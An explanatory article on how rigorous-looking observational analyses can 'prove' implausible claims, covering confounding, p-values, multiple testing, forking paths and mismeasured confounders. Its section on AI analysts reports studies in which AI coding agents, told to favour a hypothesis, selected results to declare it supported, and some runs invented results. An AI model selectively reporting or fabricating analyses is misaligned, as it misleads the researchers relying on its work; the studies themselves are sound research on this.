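# Why an implausible hypothesis can be "proved" by a rigorous-looking analysis of observational data

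## What does it mean to "prove" an unlikely claim from observational data?

Observational data, such as parish registers, wage surveys and hospital files, record what happened when no researcher assigned who was exposed to the supposed cause. Much of what people know about the effects of diet, schooling or pollution comes from such data, because nobody could run the experiment. But researchers have also used the same kinds of data and standard methods, often on purpose, to "confirm" claims that hardly anyone believes, including that pencils raise wages, that milk is addictive, that height spreads between friends and that star signs cause illness. The arithmetic in these cases is usually sound, and the error lies in inferring the claim from it.

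John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, took that step in *An Argument for Divine Providence* (1710). He had 82 years of London christening records, and boys outnumbered girls in every year. If a birth is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, the chance of this happening in any one year is at most one half, and the chance of it happening 82 years running is at most (1/2)<sup>82</sup>, about one in 4.8 million billion billion. From this Arbuthnot inferred "that it is Art, not Chance, that governs". He argued that because men lead more dangerous lives and more of them die young, a wise creator sends a surplus of boys to leave the sexes equal at the age of marriage. In a closing note, he added that polygamy is therefore contrary to the law of nature.

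The calculation is correct, and boys do outnumber girls at birth. But even odds were only one version of chance. As the philosopher Elliott Sober recounts in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli proposed another, in which each birth has an 18/35 probability of being a boy. In a year with 10,000 births, those odds give boys the majority about 998 times in 1,000. A run of 82 such years, all but impossible under even odds, would then have a better than four in five chance. Pierre-Simon Laplace read the records the same way a century after Arbuthnot. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* attributes the yearly surplus to "regular causes" that slightly favour boys, and its steadiness to the large number of births.

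The mathematician Abraham de Moivre defended Arbuthnot, writing that if someone showed us dice with 18 white faces and 17 black, we would not doubt that a craftsman had made them. Sober points out that this is a new argument. The christening records are evidence of what the odds are, but not of how they arose, since a creator and a natural process that set the same odds would leave the same records. In 1884 Carl Düsing worked out how natural selection pushes the sexes towards equal numbers at reproductive age, an explanation nobody had considered in 1710.

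### Coincidence, association and cause

Arbuthnot's conclusion combined three separate claims: that the pattern in the records is not a coincidence, that two things are associated in the world, and that one causes the other in the way proposed. Laplace's comparison of two cities shows how these claims differ.

In *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, Laplace counted 393,386 boys and 377,555 girls among the baptisms of Paris from 1745 to 1784, a ratio of about 25 to 24. London's ratio over an earlier period was about 19 to 18. The share of boys differed by only a third of a percentage point, but with 2.2 million baptisms Laplace could put the odds at more than 300,000 to 1 that the difference was real. This ruled out coincidence as the explanation for the association between city and the sex of the baptised child. Someone with a theory about Parisian air or diet could have stopped there and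 declared it confirmed.

Laplace instead went to the registers of the Paris foundling hospital. Families in the country kept their sons at home more readily than their daughters, so the infants they sent to Paris included a smaller share of boys than is usual at birth. The hospital had taken in nearly equal numbers, 163,499 boys and 159,405 girls. Laplace found that when he left out the foundlings, the Paris ratio of boys to girls returned to the 22 to 21 common in Europe. (London's ratio was still higher, so the foundlings cannot be the full explanation.) The tiny probability was good evidence of a real difference in the baptisms, but it had no bearing on whether life in Paris changes the sex of babies.

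A statistical test addresses only whether an association in the data is a coincidence. Whether the association exists outside the data depends on how the records were produced, and whether it is causal depends on many other things as well.

### Experiments, confounders and adjustment

In an experiment, the researcher decides who receives the supposed cause. In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns it at random, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance. In observational data, who receives it depends on people's own choices or the choices of others, and the reasons for those choices may themselves be related to the outcome.

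*In Praise of Observational Evidence*, by the public health researcher Lennart Finke, discusses whether having a skilled health worker at a birth in Ethiopia makes the baby more likely to be vaccinated later. A trial would have to withhold care from women in labour, so nobody will run it. Surveys already record who had a health worker present and whose baby was vaccinated. But educated women are more likely both to give birth in a clinic and to have their babies vaccinated. Education is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so makes them correlate even if the health worker makes no difference.

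The usual remedy is adjustment, which means comparing people who are alike on the confounders. Most researchers do this with regression, a method that fits an equation to the data. In its simplest form:

vaccination = *a* + *b* × health worker + *c* × education + error

*b* is a parameter, a quantity in the model that describes the population. It is the difference in vaccination between mothers who have a health worker and mothers with the same education who don't. If education were the only confounder, the survey measured it well, and the equation had the right form, *b* would be the causal effect. If the two groups also differ in wealth or distance from a clinic, *b* includes part of the effect of those differences. Statisticians call the confounding that remains after adjusting for education residual confounding.

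Finke is more optimistic about observational studies than many medical editors, and argues that richer data and better methods make them the best choice more often than people think. But Finke grants that their central assumption, that the researcher has observed every confounder, is in a sense untestable. One partial check is a negative control, an analysis of an exposure and outcome known to have no causal link. A cancer drug should not change a patient's chance of being hit by a truck, so an analysis that finds such an effect is flawed.

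*Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (Ramos, 2026) divides causal work with observational data into two parts: declaring what causes what, and estimating how large the effect is if the declaration is right. The regression belongs to the second part, so whatever it estimates, the causal assumptions remain as reasonable or unreasonable as they were before.

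### What a p-value measures

A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the effect is exactly zero (*b* = 0 in the equation above). The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one found, if there were no effect and every assumption of the analysis held. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05.

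*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it together, including the null hypothesis. A small p-value suggests that something in those assumptions is wrong, but not which part. The null hypothesis may be false, but it is also possible that the sample is skewed, the observations are not independent, or the analyst ran twenty tests and reported one. Records can also contain errors. In Arbuthnot's table, the figures for 1674 and 1704 are identical, and the 1704 total is far below those of the years on either side, so one entry was probably miscopied. This makes no difference to a run of 82, but a subtler claim could rest on such an error.

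A 95% confidence interval contains every effect size that the same test, repeated for each size, would not reject at the 0.05 threshold. If all the assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of studies over the long run. They don't account for confounding that the model leaves out.

Greenland and Rafi (2021), in *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Descriptions of Statistics*, use a study of antidepressants in pregnancy as their example. After adjustment for the mother's age, income, psychiatric history and more, children whose mothers had prescriptions received autism diagnoses at 1.59 times the rate of other children, with a 95% interval from 1.17 to 2.17. A more elaborate adjustment gave 1.61, with an interval from 0.997 to 2.59. Because that interval just includes 1, meaning no difference, the researchers concluded that the drugs were "not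 associated" with autism. Greenland and Rafi object that the association had not shrunk but had only become less precise. They object equally to treating a 61% higher rate as evidence that the drug causes that much harm, since uncontrolled bias could account for some or all of the increase.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect, so it cannot also be the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean a 97% chance that the effect is real, though many people read it that way. If a coin from a shop till is tossed five times and lands heads every time, the p-value is about 0.03, because a fair coin does this once in 32 tries. Nobody would be 97% sure that the coin is biased, because biased coins are rare. Getting from the probability of the data given a hypothesis to the probability of the hypothesis given the data requires a prior probability,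 which is how probable the hypothesis was before the new data, given everything else known. Sober notes that Arbuthnot's argument does not include prior probabilities for design or chance.

Experienced researchers make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies covering more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals. In one study, statisticians and epidemiologists were asked whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Only 12.5% of them answered both questions correctly. Some questionnaires in the review were unclear or wrong, so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but the same errors recur in studies from the 1980s to the 2020s.

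### From a parameter to a causal hypothesis

Even if a researcher avoids that mistake and establishes beyond reasonable doubt that *b* is not zero, the result may add very little support for the causal hypothesis. Lazic (2024), in *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference*, uses a legal term for confusing the two. Suppose police find fingerprints at a crime scene that match a suspect, and the laboratory puts the chance of a match with the wrong person at one in a million. That figure is about whether the suspect left the prints, not about the "ultimate issue" of guilt. If the crime took place in the suspect's own home, the prints are almost no evidence of guilt, because they would be there anyway.

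Lazic's scientific version is an invented trial of "Drug Z" for depression. Among 200 people, those on the drug improve 22% more than the rest, with a p-value of 0.004. Most readers would take that seriously if the trial was randomised and neither doctors nor patients knew who had the drug. Few would believe the same result, with the same p-value, from an observational study in which everyone knew who took what, the outcome was self-reported, and twice as many people dropped out of the drug group. A Bayesian analysis does not help by itself. It might give a probability of 0.998 that the parameter is above zero, but that probability is only about the parameter and assumes the model is correct.

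Data give a hypothesis little support when it predicts only that there will be some difference. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 seconds of arc, and few rival explanations would predict that number. But a drug's effect is only one reason to expect drug users to differ from non-users. Income, illness, doctors' habits or any other difference between the two groups could also lead us to expect this. A non-zero *b* supports all of these explanations to some degree. An unlikely explanation becomes more probable relative to its rivals only if it predicted the data better than they did.

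### What makes a claim implausible

People call a claim implausible for different reasons, some stronger than others. The strongest is that the claim conflicts with well-tested knowledge. If star signs caused illness, distant constellations would have to act on the body in a way that established physics does not allow, so all the evidence for that physics is also evidence against the claim.

A claim may instead lack any known mechanism. This is a weaker ground for doubt, since there may be a mechanism that people don't know about. Laplace describes a small irregularity in the moon's motion that most astronomers left out of their calculations because it did not seem to follow from gravitation. He then traced it to the gravitational effect of the earth's flattened shape.

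Other claims are consistent with what is known but need an effect far larger than comparable ones. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa reported that beautiful parents have more daughters. According to Discover's *Do Beautiful Parents Have More Daughters?*, 56% of the most attractive people in the survey had a daughter first, against 48% of everyone else. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Statistical challenges in estimating small effects*, expects any such effect to be under one percentage point. The survey was compatible with anything from 4 points fewer daughters to 13.3 points more, so it could hardly detect an effect of realistic size. Kanazawa offered an evolutionary explanation, that beauty benefits daughters more than sons. This adds little plausibility, because Gelman shows that a similar argument could explain the opposite result if beauty is a mark of powerful groups and power benefits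 sons more.

The statistical model behind a result can also be implausible. *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (2010) calls a model implausible when it is "conflicting with or going too far beyond existing background information", and finds that most conventional models in epidemiology fit that description. Many assume, for instance, that the records measure exposure without error. When a significant result supports an unlikely claim, a doubter must therefore often weigh the claim against a model that is also implausible.

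### Chance, confounding and dependence

Chance is one of the three main sources of false proof. It becomes a serious problem when researchers run many tests, or have enough freedom in choosing them, because some results will be significant by luck. This is called multiplicity. In the small town of Vitteaux, Laplace found 212 girls and 203 boys among 415 births, although boys usually outnumber girls at birth. Among many small towns, a few will always show such a reversal by chance, and Laplace complained about philosophers who looked for its causes.

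Confounding doesn't depend on chance, so repeating a study doesn't remove it. Ethiopian mothers' education would produce an association between health workers and vaccination in one survey after another.

The last source is dependence. Observations close together in time, space or a social network resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent observations. Arbuthnot multiplied one half by itself 82 times, as though each year were independent of the others. The London ratios vary more from year to year than independent births would allow, whatever the odds of a boy. Sober cites the historian of statistics Anders Hald, who noticed that the most extreme years, 1659 to 1661, fall together around the restoration of the monarchy, and suspected that the records were unreliable. *Arbuthnot and the Human Sex Ratio* favours epidemics as the explanation, though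 its evidence accounts for only about a fifth of the excess variation. Either faulty records or epidemics would affect many births at once. If the years had varied together in blocks of ten, Arbuthnot would have had about eight independent observations instead of 82, and the chance of boys outnumbering girls in all eight would have been one in 256.

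## Can chance alone produce the proof?

When there is no effect and every assumption of the test holds, a p-value still falls below 0.05 about once in twenty tests. Anyone who can run hundreds of tests can therefore collect significant results for almost any claim. Austin, Mamdani and colleagues did this on purpose in *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations* (2006), searching the hospital records of a whole Canadian province for links between star signs and illness.

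### Star signs in Ontario

Austin and colleagues randomly split 10,674,945 Ontario residents aged 18 to 100 into two halves. In the first half, they took the most common diagnosis among urgent hospital admissions and calculated the share of people with each star sign who were admitted for it in the year after their birthday in 2000. They then tested the sign with the highest rate against the other eleven combined. They repeated this for the next most common diagnosis, and so on, until every sign was linked to at least two illnesses.

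The analysis covered 223 diagnoses. For 72 of them (32.3%), the star sign with the highest rate of hospital admission had a significantly higher rate than the rest. Taurus had the highest rate for ten of these diagnoses, the most of any sign, and Scorpio for two, the fewest. Virgos were 40% more likely than other people to be admitted for excessive vomiting in pregnancy, and Scorpios were 80% more likely to be admitted for lymphoid leukaemia. The smallest of the 72 p-values was 0.0003.

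Austin and colleagues then took the two most common illnesses for each sign and tested these 24 associations in the second half of the population. Twenty-two were no longer significant. But Leos were still 15% more likely to go into hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding (p = 0.0483), and Sagittarians were 38% more likely to go in with a broken upper arm (p = 0.0125).

Someone who heard only about the Sagittarians would find little to criticize. The sample was over five million people, the researchers had stated the hypothesis before looking at the second half of the data, and the result matched an earlier result from different people.

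### How many successes should luck produce?

If none of the 24 associations is real, each has a 95% chance of being non-significant in the second half. The chance that all 24 are non-significant is 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or 29.2%, which leaves a 70.8% chance that at least one is significant. On average, 1.2 would be significant, and about one time in three, two or more would be.

That calculation counts significant results in either direction, but both surviving associations pointed the same way as before. By chance, a test is significant in one given direction only 2.5% of the time. Among 24 tests, the chance of at least one such repeat is about 46%, and the chance of two or more is about 12%. Two repeats are therefore a little unusual, but chance produces them far too often for them to be evidence for astrology.

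The first half needs a different calculation because Austin and colleagues looked at all twelve signs and tested the one with the highest rate. A sign chosen in advance would be significantly above the others by luck 2.5% of the time. The highest sign is significantly above the others whenever any of the twelve is, and the probability of that is roughly 1 − 0.975<sup>12</sup>, or 26%. Luck alone should therefore have produced about 58 significant results among 223 diagnoses. A reader who took the 0.05 threshold at face value would have expected no more than 11.

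### Season of birth

The actual count was 72, somewhat more than 58. The surplus may also be luck, since the calculation is approximate, or it may arise because each star sign covers a particular time of year and season of birth might affect health. Providence's *Horoscopes aside, your birth month really does affect your health* gives the example of dust mites, whose allergens usually peak between July and October. Babies born in those months are exposed to more of these allergens early in life and have had higher rates of asthma. The same article describes research at Columbia University that linked birth month to nine kinds of heart disease among New Yorkers.

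If the links between birth month and disease are real, star signs will also correlate with illness, as *Diseases are correlated with birth months* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018) points out. The post adds that the differences in risk are very small and that the New York results need to be repeated elsewhere.

One of the Ontario associations fits the New York findings quite well. At Columbia, people born in March had the highest risk of congestive heart failure. In the first half of the Ontario data, people born under Pisces, which runs from late February to late March, had the most heart failure. The excess was 13%, with a p-value of 0.0013, among the smallest of the 24. This association had the best outside support, but it did not replicate in the second half of the data, while two associations with no outside support did. The failure to replicate does not rule out a smaller effect, because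 the search tended to pick associations that chance had exaggerated.

Even a solid link between being a Leo and bleeding would not favour astrology over season of birth as the explanation. Comparing Ontario with Australia would help, because Leos are born in summer in Ontario and in winter in Australia.

### Aspirin and surnames

Austin and colleagues took the idea from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. The trial assigned aspirin at random, so confounding cannot explain the result. Within a month, 804 patients on aspirin had died, against 1,016 on placebo (p < 0.000001). According to SHEU's *Astrology aspirin and your heart*, the journal's editors or reviewers then asked whether some kinds of patient, such as men or the old, benefited more. The epidemiologist Richard Peto, one of the investigators, disliked going back through the data in this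 way. The team agreed, but put an analysis by star sign first.

Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, explains that the investigators calculated the effect of aspirin separately for each star sign, then combined the signs with the least promising results. Among Libras and Geminis, 150 patients died on aspirin and 147 on placebo, so aspirin seemed useless. Among Capricorns it seemed to halve the death rate. Chance hid a real benefit here, whereas in Ontario it had suggested harms that probably don't exist. Peto advises assuming that aspirin reduces deaths by about the same proportion in every group, and giving little weight to the separate results.

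Few doctors would withhold aspirin from a patient for being a Libra, but Peto worries that they do act on other subgroup results that are statistically no better, because those subgroups are medical. Austin and colleagues similarly say that if their own study had sorted people by clinical or demographic traits, someone would probably have found a plausible reason for many of the 72 associations.

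Planning a subgroup in advance helps, but the result can still be due to chance. Austin and colleagues cite a trial of the drug amlodipine in heart failure that found no benefit overall. In one subgroup that the investigators had specified beforehand, the drug seemed to reduce deaths, with a p-value below 0.001. A second trial, designed to test this apparent benefit, found no effect on deaths.

A small sample can produce an equally striking result if the search is wide enough. *When "facts" are not facts* (Liao, Speirs and colleagues, 2020) revisits a mock study from about 1991 of 28 infertile men who had sperm surgically extracted for fertility treatment. All seven men who went on to have a child had a G, Y or N in their surname, compared with only six of the 21 who did not have a child (p = 0.003).

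The search covered every letter, pair of letters and set of three, 2,951 combinations in all. A p-value of 0.003 or less comes up by chance about three times in a thousand, so a search of that size should produce up to nine such results by luck alone. The researchers presumably chose "GYN" from among them partly because their subject was closely related to gynaecology.

### Correcting for the number of tests

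The oldest remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive across the whole set below 5%. For the 24 tests in Ontario, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.002, and neither the Leo nor the Sagittarius association meets it.

Correcting for multiple tests requires deciding how many tests there were. Austin and colleagues reason that finding which of the twelve signs has the highest rate involves comparing every pair, which makes 66 comparisons per diagnosis and 14,718 in all. This gives a threshold of about 0.0000035. Counting one comparison per sign instead would give 2,676 tests and a threshold of about 0.00002. The smallest p-value, 0.0003, is above both thresholds, but in a less clear case, significance could depend on the count.

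Bonferroni's method also discards real effects, especially when there are many tests. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. In the usual Benjamini-Hochberg version, the researcher sorts *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position *k*, that is no larger than 0.05 × *k*/*m*. That result and all those before it count as discoveries. Gutiérrez-Hernández and García (2021), in *Multiplicity Eludes Peer Review*, recommend this approach for large sets of tests, and Bonferroni-style control for small ones where any false positive would be serious.

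Many researchers use neither. Gutiérrez-Hernández and García examined 100 highly cited COVID-19 papers that relied on p-values. Half contained at least 34 tests, and one fifth contained more than 100. Only one paper dealt with multiplicity. About half of the results in the main texts were significant, compared with 91% of those in the abstracts, so someone who read only the abstracts would see few of the nonsignificant results.

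Their main example is a survey that made headlines by reporting that walking a dog raised the risk of catching COVID-19 by 78%. The survey tested more than 40 possible risk factors. After correction by either approach, the only one left was living with someone who had COVID-19.

A claim that fails a corrected threshold may still be true. Liao and colleagues wrote about the surnames to criticize a Danish study of over a million children, which found that those born from frozen embryos had 2.43 times the usual rate of cancer. The study made 90 comparisons, and three were significant. If the comparisons were independent, there would be a 99% chance of at least one being significant by luck. The published interval for the cancer result, from 1.44 to 4.11, implies a p-value of about 0.0009, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00056 for 90 comparisons.

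That narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold, which is too strict here because the comparisons overlapped. The Danish researchers had also told readers to treat the findings as exploratory. Frozen embryos are a far more plausible cause of illness than the letter G, so the same near miss is more likely to reflect a real effect for the embryos. But the estimate was based on 14 cases of cancer, and the headlines about doubled risk did not mention the other comparisons.

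### One reported test, many possible ones

Corrections for multiple testing require a count of the tests, which is often unavailable. An analyst may run only one test and still have had many chances to get a positive result, because the data influenced the choice of test. In 2013 Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

Suppose an analyst must make five yes-or-no choices, such as whether to drop some extreme values, adjust for income, or combine two age groups. That makes 32 possible analyses. The analyst looks at the data, makes each choice for a sensible reason, and runs one analysis. If the data had been different, other choices would have seemed sensible. The p-value is correct only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like, so it can be wrong without the analyst cheating or even noticing. Because the 32 analyses share most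 of their data, they offer fewer chances of a false positive than 32 separate studies would, but more than a single analysis chosen in advance.

A single choice of analysis is sometimes enough to make a difference look statistically significant. Ernst (2021), in *Astrology determines mortality torture the data until they confess*, discusses a study of 798 intensive care patients with severe sepsis, 70 of them born under Pisces. Within 90 days, 35.7% of the Pisces patients had died, compared with 48% of the others. The p-value was 0.03, but it came from a one-sided test, which counts only results in one direction. The usual two-sided test would have given a p-value just above the 0.05 threshold. The 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.54 to 1.03, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

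Researchers have studied how much such choices matter by giving many teams the same data and question. In a 2018 project led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not. In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported on 73 teams who had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In a random sample of 20 of these teams, 22% of the estimates were significantly negative, 19% were significantly positive and the rest were not significant.

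Both projects found that the analysts' own expectations had little to do with their results. George Borjas and Breznau reached a different conclusion when they reanalysed the immigration data in 2026. Teams opposed to immigration tended to measure it by the number of immigrants already in a country, and to use fewer countries. Teams in favour more often measured recent arrivals. Both choices are defensible, but each tended to produce results that supported the team's own view. This comparison is also observational, though, and people who oppose immigration may differ from those who favour it in training or discipline.

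### Experiments with AI analysts

Researchers can assign a belief, at random or by design, to an AI system that writes and runs its own statistical code, and then repeat the analysis many times. Three groups did this in 2026, and they disagree about whether the assigned belief changes the conclusion.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of the red card data, an American election survey, and a trial of whether AI help slows programmers down. Some of the AI analysts received neutral instructions. Others were told to treat the hypothesis as probably false, and others to treat it as true. Two more groups were told to look for supporting results, one of them by almost any means. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results.

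The most determined searchers declared the hypothesis supported more often than the sceptical analysts did, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the programming trial. Belief alone made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the most determined searchers' runs and 23% of the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They ran each tool 20 times under each set of instructions. Telling the tools that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy changed their methods but not their average estimates. The number of runs in which the tool declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, increases small enough to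 be due to chance.

An instruction to select the results closest to the hypothesis had a much larger effect on Claude Code, whose favourable verdicts rose from two out of 20 to 18 while its estimates hardly changed. Codex's rose only from three to five. More of Claude Code's runs now had no stated rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of the twelve runs without a rule ended in a favourable verdict.

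*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that belief alone was enough to produce the "proof". AI analysts studied questions about immigration, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and weight. Each analyst received a short paragraph stating a belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It then fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, seeing the earlier results as it went, and chose one of the 100 models to report.

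On immigration, the reports of analysts with opposite beliefs differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposite views. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, the gap between the analysts' reports shrank to 0.008. Only chance patterns remained in the scrambled data, but analysts on each side still found ones that suited them.

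An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. In the logs, two analysts with opposite beliefs got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple model. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Both responses are reasonable, but each analyst was more willing to question the result it did not expect.

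The difference in design probably explains much of the disagreement. Miao and colleagues required a long search, followed by a single choice of what to report. The two sides' results were almost identical in the first round, diverged as the search went on, and diverged further when the analysts made that choice. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, so a biased final choice would not show up in their estimates. They also compared a biased analyst with a neutral one, which should give a smaller gap than comparing two analysts with opposite biases. Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because the average model also drifted in Miao and colleagues' experiment. The groups also used different AI models, and nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

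Miao and colleagues then compared the human analyses with the AI ones. For each reported result, they calculated an m-value, which is twice the share of acceptable analyses of the same data whose results are at least as far out on the same side of the distribution. If researchers reported typical analyses, 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05. Among the human reports on immigration, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones.

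This suggests that people selected their results, though significant results tend to lie towards the edges anyway. The rate among the AI analysts' own significant results was 16.7%. An analysis may also be unusual because its author knew something the others did not. Each AI run cost about $1.68 and took a quarter of an hour, so it is cheap both to search for a result and to check whether someone else did. The established defences are preregistration, held-out data and specification curves, which all limit or expose the choice of analysis.

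### One test per paper

Multiple testing can also occur across a literature, even if each paper contains one honest test. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) examines and interviews thousands of Americans in every two-year round. Its data are free to download, and the latest round has over 700 variables. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each linked one such variable to one health condition. About four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

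Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. These papers separately linked it to blood pressure, dental health, vitamin C, pesticides and much else, and none corrected for multiple testing. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one set and corrected for the false discovery rate, only 13 remained significant.

They used a stricter version of the method, suited to variables that correlate with one another. For 28 tests, it divides the usual p-value limits by about 3.9. The link with inflammatory bowel disease has the thirteenth smallest p-value, 0.002, and passes because this is below its limit of about 0.006. The link with muscle mass does not pass, because its p-value of 0.008 is above its limit of just under 0.007.

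All 28 would have survived the ordinary version. The largest p-value was 0.044, and the limit for the largest is always 0.05, so when every result in a set is significant, they all pass. The correction works only if the count also includes the non-significant results, most of which are unpublished. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish how many hypotheses people had tested. The stricter method gives the same answer here as the ordinary one would for about 110 tests, and the true number may well be higher.

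The papers also showed signs of flexible choices about which data to use. Of 14 papers about one marker of inflammation, only four used all the survey years available. Two papers linked the marker to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. Some authors may have had good reasons for leaving years out, and Suchak and colleagues do not allege misconduct in any particular paper. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to academics, caused the surge. The timing fits, but they did not show that any particular paper came from either.

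A follow-up study, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025), counted papers that repeated an analysis already done on the same survey, with the same supposed cause and the same outcome. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same dietary and lifestyle score to kidney disease. Because they draw on the same survey, any chance pattern in its data will appear in all the papers that use the same years, and a casual reader might mistake them for six separate confirmations.

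Three of the repeated papers report that people with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed. In another analysis of NHANES, this association vanished after adjustment for diet quality and for whether people could afford enough food. Maupin and colleagues counted 30 citations of the three simple papers by other researchers, and two of the more careful one. The association was probably not a coincidence, so a correction for multiplicity would be the wrong remedy.

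## Why do false causes survive statistical adjustment?

Adjustment removed the link between vitamin D and depression because the survey included questions about diet and access to food. Many surveys omit the confounder or measure it poorly. Part of the false effect then survives adjustment, and a larger sample makes it look more certain without removing it.

### The size of the false effect

The Ethiopian mothers show where the false effect comes from. The full equation was:

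vaccination = *a* + *b* × health worker + *c* × education + error

Suppose the analyst has no record of education. Mothers who had a health worker at the birth also had more schooling on average, so education can be written as:

education = *k* + *d* × health worker + remainder

Here *d* is the difference in average schooling between the two groups, and the remainder is unrelated to having a health worker. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

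vaccination = (*a* + *ck*) + (*b* + *cd*) × health worker + (*c* × remainder + error)

An analyst who leaves education out therefore estimates *b* + *cd* instead of *b*. The extra term, *cd*, which economists call omitted-variable bias, is the confounder's effect on the outcome multiplied by its association with the exposure. Suppose each year of schooling raises the chance of vaccination by 3 percentage points, and mothers with a health worker have on average four more years of schooling than mothers without one. Even if health workers make no difference, the analyst will estimate that they raise vaccination by 12 points.

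Under this formula, the bias is zero if either *c* or *d* is zero, and usually small if either is small. A yes-or-no confounder that raises vaccination by 3 points cannot produce a false effect of more than 3 points, even if every mother with a health worker has the confounder and no other mother does. Naming a possible confounder is therefore not enough to explain away a large association.

Confounding depends on the size of *c* and *d*, not on their statistical significance. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* quotes researchers who overlooked this. One team argued that most differences between patients in different countries could not confound its result because they were not significantly associated with the outcome. In a small study, a confounder can easily be strong enough to bias the result even if its association with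 the outcome is not significant at the 0.05 level.

The formula does not include the number of people in the study, so with a million mothers the analyst would still find 12 points, with a much narrower confidence interval. The formula also applies when the analyst has adjusted for some confounders and missed others. Then *d* is the difference in the missing confounder between mothers who are alike on everything in the model.

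### Confounders recorded with error

*Confounding in epidemiological studies* (Davey Smith and Phillips, 1992) uses the example of yellow fingers, which are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both. Adjusting for smoking removes the association only if the researchers know how much each person smokes. If they asked only "Do you smoke?", light and heavy smokers would be in the same group. The heavy smokers would tend to have yellower fingers, so yellow fingers would still predict cancer after adjustment.

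Suppose a confounder has a correlation of 0.6 with both an exposure and an outcome, and the exposure has no effect on the outcome. The confounder alone then produces a correlation of 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) between them. Suppose also that the researchers' measure of the confounder has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 30% of its variation is error. Its correlations with the exposure and the outcome are then only about 0.5 (0.6 × √0.7), so adjusting for it removes only part of the 0.36.

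The correlation that remains after adjustment is called a partial correlation. When the confounder's record is equally correlated with the exposure and the outcome, as here, the partial correlation is:

(0.36 − 0.502²) / (1 − 0.502²) = 0.108 / 0.748 = 0.144

Adjustment has cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.14, and a reader could easily mistake the remaining correlation for the effect of the exposure. With 1,000 people, its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is about 4.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000005. Anything above roughly 2 is significant at the 0.05 level. With 10,000 people, the t-statistic is 14.6.

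| Reliability of the confounder's record | Correlation left after adjustment | Expected t-statistic, 1,000 people | Expected t-statistic, 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.36 | 12.2 | 38.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 8.2 | 26.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 4.6 | 14.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most survey questions have a reliability below 0.9. A reliability of 0.9 is usually enough to prevent a false positive in a study of 1,000 people, but not in one of 10,000.

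Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 days of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. The correlation between them was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left it at 0.33 (p < 0.001). When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales still significantly predicted deaths after adjustment for these ratings in 92% of the runs.

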